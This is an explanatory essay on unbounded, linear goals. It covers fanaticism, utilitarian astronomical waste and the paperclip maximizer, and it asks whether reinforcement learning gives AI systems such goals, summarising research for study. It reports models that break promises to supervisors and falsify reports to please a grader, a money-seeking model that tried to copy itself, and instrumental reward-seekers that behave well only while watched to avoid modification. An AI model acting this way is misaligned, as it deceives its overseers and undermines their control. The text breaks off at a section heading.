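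A linear agent that ignored probabilities below one in a million would refuse to give Pascal's mugger its wallet. It would also refuse to stake a galaxy on a 1 in 10 million chance of the universe, although that gamble is worth 2,000 galaxies on average. And it would ignore a one-in-a-billion danger from humanity, as long as all such dangers together stayed below one in a million. The lost sunlight and the delay would still be reasons not to spare Earth.

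The rule gives implausible results near the threshold. It ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold beneath a chance of creating one life just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only about a trillionth of a per cent. Above the threshold, the agent gambles as recklessly as it would without the rule. The chance that dark energy is fading is surely more than one in a million, so the rule would not remove the possibility of unlimited reach from the agent's calculations.

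The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring small chances by arguing that agents with limited time and computing power can't calculate probabilities exactly. Wilkinson replies that if this lets an agent ignore probabilities below some small number, the same argument lets it ignore those below twice that number, then three times, and so on until it may ignore everything.

Wilkinson also proves that anyone who rejects these long shots must accept one of two odd consequences. The first is that multiplying every payoff by the same number can reverse a preference. For example, the agent with U = R/(R + 1) prefers a 60 per cent chance of 20 billion galaxies to one galaxy for certain, but prefers 1,000 galaxies for certain to a 60 per cent chance of 20 trillion. The second is that an arbitrarily small difference in probability can outweigh any difference in payoff, as it does at a threshold.

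He would rather accept the long shots, a view he calls fanaticism. On this view, for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the sure benefit if the prize is large enough, even though it is finite. Most people find this absurd, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

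But an agent that accepts every long shot has Lin's problems. She would give something up to avoid learning how a game turned out, and she would reject advice from a friend who shared her goals and knew more than she did. Russell and Isaacs observe that the usual arguments for expected utility in finite choices apply just as strongly against preferences like hers. Omohundro's self-improving machine would remove a habit that made it lose for no gain, but it would also try to protect its goal, and Lin's habit comes from her goal.

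## Happy minds as a moral goal

Some people want the universe to hold as many happy lives as possible. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by summed welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes. One more happy life adds the same amount to the sum whether a thousand or 10⁵⁰ others exist. If each such life takes about the same matter and energy, the goal is therefore linear in resources, like the paperclip maximizer's.

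Tarsney and Thomas describe two related theories that are linear in the same way. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding, so a life adds value only if its welfare is above that amount. The total view implies that, however good the lives in one population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and defenders of critical-level utilitarianism hope to avoid it. Prioritarianism gives more weight to a gain for someone badly off than to an equal gain for someone well off. This makes value nonlinear in each person's welfare, but a second galaxy with the same mixture of lives still doubles the total.

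People can have linear wants without holding any moral theory. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the examples of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 and someone who wants galaxies as collector's items.

### Lives lost every second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks what delay costs on the total view. Stars are already burning with nobody using their light, and that energy could have supported happy lives. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has about 10¹³ stars. He takes each star to be able to power 10⁴² operations a second and a human mind to need about 10¹⁷, so the number of minds that could run at once is

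10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom also considers the case of 10 billion biological people around each star. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion lives.

On these figures, anyone who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. But Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should put safety before speed. Delays would realistically last years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose all the value of the future it made impossible. He reckons that lowering this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

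The size of the total doesn't affect this comparison, because a larger total raises the value of avoiding a second of delay and of cutting extinction risk by a percentage point in the same proportion. This holds even for Bostrom's later estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives for the reachable universe, which implies that nearly 10⁴¹ potential lives are lost each second to receding galaxies alone. Writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom meant the loss from delay. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* mentions "astronomical stakes" as a better name for the loss from extinction.

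Bostrom's argument also works for people who value friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure. They only have to count each life fully, no matter how many others exist, and not discount the future. Some of what they value, such as diversity, may have diminishing returns, as long as a significant part does not.

### What a pure version would build

An agent with a linear goal does best by using every star in the way that yields the most value per unit of energy. An agent that thinks pleasure is the only good would therefore make hedonium, which EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines as the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The entry credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. "Utilitronium" is a broader term for fairly uniform matter arranged for the most utility of any kind. Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* notes that for a paperclip maximizer,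 utilitronium is paperclips.

Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* argues that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure over pain, seem committed to converting all accessible matter into utilitronium, including people and animals. Bostrom's figures for computing support this. If a star can power 10²⁵ minds, the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, more than half a million times the present population. A machine that maximized only pleasure would have the same reasons as a paperclip maximizer not to spare Earth.

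Many people who accept adding up welfare still recoil from this, partly because the most efficient pleasure might not belong to anyone they would recognize as a person. *Why I hope certain hedonic utilitarians don't control the long-term future* describes beings that never make plans or update their beliefs, and perhaps moments of pleasure without anything worth calling a mind. According to LessWrong, people who dislike the prospect take it as evidence that happiness isn't the only thing worth wanting for its own sake.

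That inference does not change the goal's linear form. Someone who wants lives that include friendship and discovery can still think that twice as many such lives are twice as good. They would get fewer lives from each star, and they would consider a universe of hedonium nearly as great a loss as a universe of paperclips.

Pain can add up in the same way. Shulman argued that hardware built for pleasure and hardware built for pain ("dolorium") could be equally energy-efficient. The philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that this ignores how hard the hardware is to make, and that machines for producing pain might be easier to build or need fewer resources. A linear view that counts suffering as well as happiness therefore allows for futures far worse than an empty universe.

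### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value possible, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. A world that seems wonderful could fall far short because of one ongoing moral catastrophe or many small flaws. If the value of the future were the product of ten factors, each at 90 per cent of its best, the future would achieve only about 35 per cent of the value possible.

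In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, MacAskill described two obvious ways to fall short on a linear view. People might use only a small share of the resources within reach, or they might use them inefficiently. The two shortfalls multiply, so a civilization that settled a tenth of the reachable galaxies and got a hundredth of the possible value from each would achieve a thousandth of the possible value overall.

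The second shortfall is hard to avoid because, plausibly, very few uses of matter come close to the best one. Two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which sizes and kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences to agree on these questions with expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Either person might see the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted.

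A future can fall far short of the best possible one without being bleak. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might still be worth only a tiny fraction of what a great future could be.

Views on which value has a ceiling can make the target much easier to hit. MacAskill's example is a "common-sense eutopia", a large and very happy population in the Solar System, free of war and with complete scientific understanding, that lasts for 5 billion years until the Sun has passed through its red giant phase. On a linear view, this is worth less than one part in 10²² of what the reachable stars could provide, so a sure eutopia is worse than a gamble with one chance in 10²² of an ideal society around every star and near-certain extinction otherwise. MacAskill finds this the most troubling problem for classical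 utilitarianism. Even when no tiny probabilities are involved, he thinks it problematic to swap the eutopia for a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a eutopia 20 times as large, although the gamble has twice the expected value.

If value has an upper bound, MacAskill thinks it is probably very low by cosmic standards, so that the eutopia in the Solar System would already achieve more than half of the maximum. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had pointed out that resources bring diminishing returns when the population is fixed. MacAskill agreed that this is true with present technology but thought life extension could change it, because people who could live indefinitely might use the resources of each additional star to live more happy years. More resources could also support more people.

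A low ceiling on value fits common sense better than the linear view does, but its defenders have to explain why the ceiling is at that level. Tyler John, another participant in Tremlett's symposium, thought it would be very odd if 10¹² people were wonderful and any more added nothing. David Manheim suggested a possible explanation, which is that near-identical lives might add less value than different ones, so value would level off as new kinds of life ran out. MacAskill had no positive view that he was excited about and called the whole subject a mess.

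People who gain little from resources beyond a modest amount are easy to satisfy. Forethought imagines a deal in which they turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. Each side then gets nearly everything it wants. Two groups with different linear goals, such as total utilitarians and paperclip maximizers, would find such a deal much harder to reach. Each has a use for every galaxy, and a galaxy used in the way that best serves one goal will usually do little for the other.

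### Averages, and people who already exist

Average utilitarianism seems to remove the reason to fill the universe, though the earlier result about large background populations limits this. MacAskill describes another way it could lead back to the linear view. If one possible person's welfare could keep rising in proportion to resources, an averager should give that person everything. The average would then also rise in proportion to resources, at a rate divided by the number of people who have ever lived. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, objects to the average view because, if the average life were torture, adding people whose lives were slightly less bad would count as an improvement.

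St Jules himself holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, which has the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people", nobody loses out by never being born.

Mogensen argues that this has an absurd implication. Each column below is a possible outcome, each number is one person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

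| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same three people and the same total welfare, 9, so a utilitarian should think D no worse than C. (Mogensen calls D better, but the argument works even if they are equally good.) D is therefore at least as good as B. D is A with one happy person added. If adding happy people makes no difference, D is no better than A, so B can't be better than A either. Yet B seems better, because it avoids a life not worth living and has two good lives in its place.

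St Jules grants that the example is compelling against a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst, but he would let the ranking depend on which outcomes are being compared. Mogensen doubts that this helps, since an outcome can come about without anyone choosing it from a list of options. The argument is a serious objection to the view, though someone could accept it and still think that people now alive matter more than people who might never exist.

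Bostrom works out what a person-affecting utilitarian should do about existential risk. If nobody alive will live to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to sudden extinction. He ranks that roughly alongside poverty and disease, as a very important concern but not an overriding one. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that people now alive could live for a billion happy years, each of them stands to lose 10 million years on average, or 250,000 times as much. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people of modest means, so Bostrom isn't sure that cosmic wealth would add so much to anyone's well-being, but he sees no clear reason why longer lives and greater mental powers must bring sharply diminishing returns.

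Speed matters much more on this view. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of those alive. If advanced technology would save everyone still living when it arrived, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by about the same proportion, for example from 50 to 50.4 per cent. A total utilitarian would accept the same delay for a gain of one part in 5 billion.

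### Karnofsky's warning

People disagree so much about what is good that someone who picks one theory and maximizes it could do great harm. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, gives this warning to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. Maximizing one quantity means putting aside everything else, and he thinks this is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have the right one. He notes that this resembles the worry that a powerful AI might maximize something slightly different from what people want.

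Some effective altruists think that the more people there are in the long-run future, the better, while others think something close to the opposite. If both groups pursued their aims without restraint, they would have to treat each other as enemies. Karnofsky also doubts that utilitarianism reliably requires people to keep promises or argue honestly. He thinks effective altruists mostly behave well because they are moderate people with mixed values, and he worries about relying on that.

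One reader replied that confusion about the good may protect people, because those who are unsure what to maximize hedge and keep their options open. But if they handle that uncertainty by maximizing a weighted sum of theories, like the person in Beckstead and Thomas's example, the linear theory can still determine almost everything they do.

### How much a paperclip maximizer would destroy

Suppose a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and takes the reachable universe, where people would otherwise have created 10⁵⁸ happy lives. How bad this is depends on the moral view. The table compares the whole loss with the harm to the 8 billion people alive. For the average view, suppose that 10¹⁸ other minds with a welfare of 1 exist whatever happens, future minds have a welfare of 2, and each person alive loses one unit. For the bounded view, suppose that value follows n/(n + S), where n is the number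 of lives and S is 5 × 10¹⁷, enough for 10 billion people at a time over 5 billion years.

| View | Whole loss divided by the harm to people alive |
|---|---|
| Total | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Average | about 100 million |
| Bounded | about 60 million |
| Person-affecting, present people only | 1 |

Under the average and bounded views, the future still matters far more than the people now alive, but the distant galaxies matter very little. By Bostrom's figures for computing, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, enough to bring either measure within a millionth of its maximum. Under these views, a maximizer would therefore do nearly all its damage by taking the Solar System, and taking the other 20 billion galaxies would add little. The distant galaxies would matter more under the average view if the other minds were much more numerous, perhaps because of alien civilizations, since the average view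 would then be more like the total view.

The figure for the total view depends on what people would have done with the stars. MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. That reduces the expected loss to between 5 × 10⁵⁶ and 10⁵⁷ lives. If people would have stayed in the Solar System anyway, the loss would include only what they would have built there.

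On some views that focus on suffering, a universe of paperclips could be better than a settled one. Qualia Computing describes a negative utilitarian as someone who thinks we have no moral duties left once suffering is gone. A maximizer whose machines felt nothing would leave no suffering behind, so a negative utilitarian might see no harm in the empty galaxies, even while counting the deaths of 8 billion people as a terrible harm.

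## Whether trained AI systems come to have linear goals

The harm a paperclip maximizer would do matters only if someone might build one, and developers don't write utility functions into modern AI systems by hand. They first train a large language model to predict text. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In a typical task, the model tries to fix a bug and gets one point if the tests pass and none if they fail. No task involves resources on the scale of a galaxy, so it takes some argument to show that this training could produce a goal that gives an agent a use for galaxies.

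### What training leaves undecided

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the objective that training optimizes from the objective, if any, that the trained network pursues through its own planning. The two need to agree only on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to a program that is trained to tell cats from dogs and learns to label white animals as dogs, because that rule happened to work for its training pictures.

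Training leaves open whether an AI's goal is linear or saturating, because the two are hard to tell apart at small stakes. If the largest training project used a thousand tonnes of steel, an AI that wanted paperclips without limit and one whose desire for them levelled off at a planet's mass would get the same scores, so selecting on those scores can't favour either goal.

Evolution shows how much a learned goal can differ from the criterion that produced it. Natural selection favours leaving more descendants, with no upper limit, yet it produced people who use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. Most human wants can be satisfied, although a few, such as curiosity, have no obvious limit. An open-ended criterion can therefore produce mostly satiable goals, and a bounded criterion might produce an open-ended one.

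### Reasons to expect an open-ended goal

Simplicity seems to favour open-ended goals mainly when the training tasks themselves reward quantity. "The more paperclips, the better" is a shorter rule than "the more paperclips, the better, up to 10²⁰", so if networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, they might leave out the limit. But "make the tests pass" is also simple, and it is fully achieved once all the tests pass.

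Reinforcement learning also pushes towards linearity in one respect, because it raises the average score. Suppose a trading agent is rewarded for profit and can choose between a safe deal worth $1,000 and an even chance of $3,000 or nothing. The gamble earns $1,500 on average, so over many attempts the algorithm strengthens the habit of gambling. An agent that trains on deals of up to a million dollars should end up roughly risk-neutral about sums of that size. Whether it would be risk-neutral about a trillion dollars depends on how the habit generalizes. Tasks marked pass or fail don't push towards linearity in this way, because no attempt can earn more than one point.

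Training on longer tasks may also matter. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a LessWrong post, says that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, which continues a passage as its training data would and doesn't try to bring anything about. Rewarding success in long projects should instead favour models that plan towards outcomes, and such models have reasons to seek power. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise holds that a superintelligence would very likely be goal-oriented and would very likely have the wrong goals. Both are arguments that AI systems will have goals, but those goals need not be linear in matter and energy, since an agent can have a limited goal such as a clean kitchen.

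An agent that has needed money in thousands of tasks might also come to want money for its own sake, and there is no natural limit to how much it could want. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tests something similar within single runs. The agents' assigned goal was to keep emissions low, but they first spent a phase pursuing profit as a means. The longer that phase lasted, the further every model drifted from its assigned goal afterwards. The drift came more from failing to act than from acting, so it looks more like inertia than a growing desire for profit.

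Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The model learned to exploit its cooperative opponent. It then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one in which a player decides how to share a sum with a stranger. A desire for more without limit might also carry over from one task to another, though it is a different trait from keeping more of a fixed sum.

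### Reasons to expect habits and mixed motives

Many trained behaviours need no goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A habit like this is tied to its setting and gives the agent no use for a second coin or for more matter to make coins from.

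Reinforcement learning may also select among existing strategies more than it creates new ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions by Qwen, a family of Chinese language models, before and after reinforcement learning. Training changed how often the models used each of their existing strategies, and a framework with no new strategies accounts for the results. Sometimes the models solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts, because training had suppressed strategies that those problems needed. In a small simulation from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, strategies that a model happens to try early get rewarded and become more common, so the final result can depend on where the model started. Language models start from human writing, in which people mostly have many wants, few of them unlimited. A linear motive is still possible, since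 one unlimited want among many can direct most of an agent's resources, but nothing in this process singles out such a want.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to make this precise. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which for a fixed set of possible answers reads

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω is the factor by which one round of training multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and one round makes those answers 1.5 times as common. The trait's average rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

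Selection directly favours a linear motive only if it produces higher-scoring answers than other motives do. On small tasks it produces the same answers as a saturating motive, so selection favours neither. A linear motive could still spread if it usually accompanied a trait that raised scores. Persistence is a plausible candidate, because an agent that always wants more is slow to give up.

### Whether wanting reward is a linear goal

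High reward is the one thing every training task has in common, so an agent might come to want reward itself. Its goal could then have almost any shape, depending on exactly what it wanted.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the single task in front of it. If the most it can get is one point, its utility is the probability of getting that point. This is a saturating goal, like making sure that a car is red. The AI would want more resources only to secure the point, perhaps by taking over the grader and defending it. The deadline also limits which resources it can use. If the episode ends tomorrow, the AI can't fetch anything from more than half a light day away, which rules out every other star.

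An agent that wants the number in its reward register to be as high as possible is a stranger case. A register of n bits can hold whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit of memory doubles the highest score. If the agent may enlarge the register, its goal is convex, with each unit of matter worth far more than the last, and it would stake everything it owned on almost any chance of more memory. If the register has a fixed size, the agent can fill it once and then has only to guard it. (Standard formats for decimal numbers even include a value for infinity, which fits in 64 bits.)

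The goal becomes linear if the agent wants the most points in total across all the episodes it can arrange. Each additional computer could then let it run more easy tasks and award itself more points. By Bostrom's figures, a star can power 10⁴⁷ operations a second, so if an episode took 10²⁰ operations, each star would add 10²⁷ points a second. Such an agent would have as much reason to want distant galaxies as a paperclip maximizer. Many training algorithms discount later rewards, and an agent that inherited the discount might be easier to satisfy. If it could earn at most one point per step, and each step counted for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth no more than 100 points, though that limit fails if the agent can run many tasks at once.

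A wide version of the goal may be easier to learn than it looks. Anders observes in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* that human writing tends to refer to an AI model by name in the singular, as if all its running copies were one individual. Early in training, a model might therefore pursue reward for every copy that shares its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers could strengthen this tendency by trying to give a model one stable character across all its conversations. The goal would become linear only if it also included copies that the model made purely to collect reward.

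All of this concerns agents that want reward for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seekers. Other agents might be instrumental reward-seekers, which seek reward only as a means, for instance to avoid modification until they can pursue something else. The two kinds behave alike while a grader is watching, so an instrumental reward-seeker's good behaviour is no evidence of whether its final goal is linear.

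### How the pull of the grader grows

Højmark and colleagues measured whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about its grader. They used four snapshots from one long training run of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. An honest model and a reward-seeker behave the same way whenever the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed what the model believed to tell the two apart.

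They trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and style guides. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
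|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and put the grader in conflict with users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

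In this experiment the model chooses whom to please on one task, and an agent that wanted only one point would make the same choice as an agent that wanted unlimited points. The method could be adapted to tell them apart, at least for small amounts. Invented documents might describe one coding style as always earning one point and another as earning three points half the time. A model that valued reward linearly would pick the second style, while a model that wanted only one point would pick the first.

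More varied training could strengthen this pull. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that score well without it. In this model, such reasoning wins if training is varied enough, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. Suppose an AI trains for 1,000 rounds, spread evenly across different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 rounds of practice if there are ten kinds, but only about one if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 1,000 rounds, however many kinds there are.

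If this is right, training on more kinds of task should produce agents with a more general motive than fixing code or winning at chess. But a general motive can still be limited. For example, wanting full marks on whatever task comes next is useful in every environment, but an agent with that motive has nothing more to gain from a task once it has full marks.

### The shape of stated preferences

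Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, come closest to measuring the shape of a model's utility function. They took 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a utility to each event, using

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the event's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The more reliably a model picks x, the further apart the two utilities are.

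Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

For quantities, such as numbers of lives or amounts of well-being, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

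U(N) = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each good. They report that it often fits very well, and they dropped cases where it didn't. This is a logarithmic utility function, so on these figures the models are insatiable about lives but far from linear. Saving 100 people for certain is as good as an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, whereas a linear agent would value that gamble at 505 lives.

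The curve may partly reflect how easily a model can tell two amounts apart. A model asked to choose between 10 and 20 saved lives will pick 20 nearly every time. Between 1,000,010 and 1,000,020, its choices may be less consistent, and the method counts that inconsistency as a small difference in utility, even if the model would readily choose to save ten more people. Choices between gambles are better evidence of a model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested some and found that larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This gives some support to treating the curve as a measure of the models' utilities, but not to extrapolating it to galaxies.

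Another of their results would make expansion more attractive. In choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to five years later, GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of t divides value by 1 + kt. Exponential discounting at 1 per cent a year made the Andromeda galaxy worthless to an agent on Earth. A hyperbolic discounter that started at the same rate would divide the galaxy's value by only about 25,000, and a linear agent would still launch a probe to claim it. But choices about money over five years are weak evidence of how a system would discount over 2.5 million years.

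In the same experiments, larger models had stronger preferences against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. A goal of maximizing only paperclips would not include such a preference.

### Runaway behaviour in small games

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can stop when they have enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini played simple games of 100 rounds, with ten trials per model. In each round, the model was given its past actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers. The models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one randomly fluctuating quantity near a target. When they had to keep two quantities near their targets, they often succeeded for a while and then drove one of them far too high.

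In one trial, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to its second quantity, then 20, then 25, and eventually 325 at a time, ending 10,978 above a target of 100. In another game, the model had ten units per round to put into two stocks, with logarithmic rewards for each and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first stock from round 11 to the end. An explicit hint about balance improved the results, but some trials still went wrong.

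An agent that wanted the highest total reward would not have played as these models did, though their failures closely resemble the runaway optimizers to which Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare them. When GPT-4o mini added 325 units near the end of its trial, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. Over its whole game, Claude 3.5 Haiku earned roughly 250 points from its two stocks, where an even split would have earned nearly 340, and it lost more than 21,000 in penalties for imbalance. GPT-4o mini does not seem to have wanted only consumption either, since it could have typed an enormous number straight away. Adding five more each time looks more like the continuation of a pattern, which is the first explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest.

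They also suggest that training may teach models to add objectives together with fixed weights. If two goods count in proportion to their amounts, the best plan puts every unit into whichever good has the larger weight and neglects the other. That would be a real bias towards linear goals, and they propose training on concave rewards to counter it. They can't tell from their games whether this bias caused these failures. They describe the patterns without giving overall scores, so it is also hard to tell how common each one was.

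Yufei He and colleagues looked for instrumental goals in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They expected models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, to be more prone to such goals than models trained on human feedback, so they compared the two. In some of their early experiments, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. This is evidence about instrumental convergence but hardly any evidence about linearity, because copying itself would help both an agent that wanted a thousand dollars and one that wanted all the money in the world.

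### Coherent pursuit or a hot mess

An agent that filled the universe with paperclips would have to pursue one goal consistently through an enormous number of steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or like confusion. They had models attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

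error = bias² + variance.

The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance (its answers scatter) rather than bias (it gives the same wrong answer every time).

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently nearly every time. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

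In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), which means the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

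This is evidence against a machine that steadily carries out a plan over millions of years, at least for models like these, but it is weaker evidence about what goals such a machine would have. The tests have correct answers, and a hidden goal of making paperclips would rarely change a model's answers on a science exam. Hägele and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that almost none of the possible systems of this general type would optimize a fixed goal. This argument is open to the same objection as Gallow's use of randomly chosen desires, because developers don't pick systems at random, and they are trying hard to build ones that can finish long projects.

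Scattered errors are also easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If a model's error is made up of 0.3 variance and 0.2 bias, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.01 and leaves the bias at 0.2. They think averaging is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo an action and try again. But many copies of an agent could still compare plans before any of them acted, and a paperclip maximizer could count its clips and change a plan that wasn't working.

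The researchers add that their tasks had well-specified targets. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models became more capable and their other errors shrank. The o3 snapshots may be an early case. Late in training, a change in what the model believed about its grader raised its rate of broken promises from 9 to 87 per cent. The effect is large and consistent, but the model still had no way to show whether one passing grade would be enough for it.

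## How the paperclip maximizer shaped the case for catastrophic risk

For more than twenty years, people have used the paperclip maximizer to explain why advanced AI might kill everyone. Most of the case for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on it, although critics often attack it as if the whole case did. Experiments on trained models have found habits, mixed motives and a growing tendency to pursue what the grader rewards, but nothing like a wish for endless paperclips.

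### Where the example came from

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer is in an email Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In an argument about hostile AIs, he wrote that they would disturb him less if he thought they would have any of the qualities under discussion, beyond intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the idea without introducing or explaining it.

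Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky had used the example publicly nearly five months earlier. But speakers usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his version first. He cites Yudkowsky twice on other subjects and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the example was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembered sending, but nobody has publicly produced it.

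Yudkowsky and Keith Henson were already arguing about a paperclip-making AI on 15 February 2004, in their exchange about colliding galaxies on SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky founded. Neither explained what the AI was. One attempt to date the paperclip maximizer puts its first discussion on the same list in June 2004, which is too late.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry has twice changed its account of who came up with the paperclip maximizer. An older version credits Bostrom. A page history on the Alignment Forum shows an editor replacing a line about conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, "circa 2003", with one that credits Yudkowsky alone. The two may also have thought of paperclips independently. The reasoning is older than the example, since Bostrom had argued by email in the 1990s that a machine might kill everyone because it was slightly better off with their atoms. The paperclip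 example gave the machine a mundane goal, which made it clear that the machine would not be acting out of hatred.

### Two lessons from one machine

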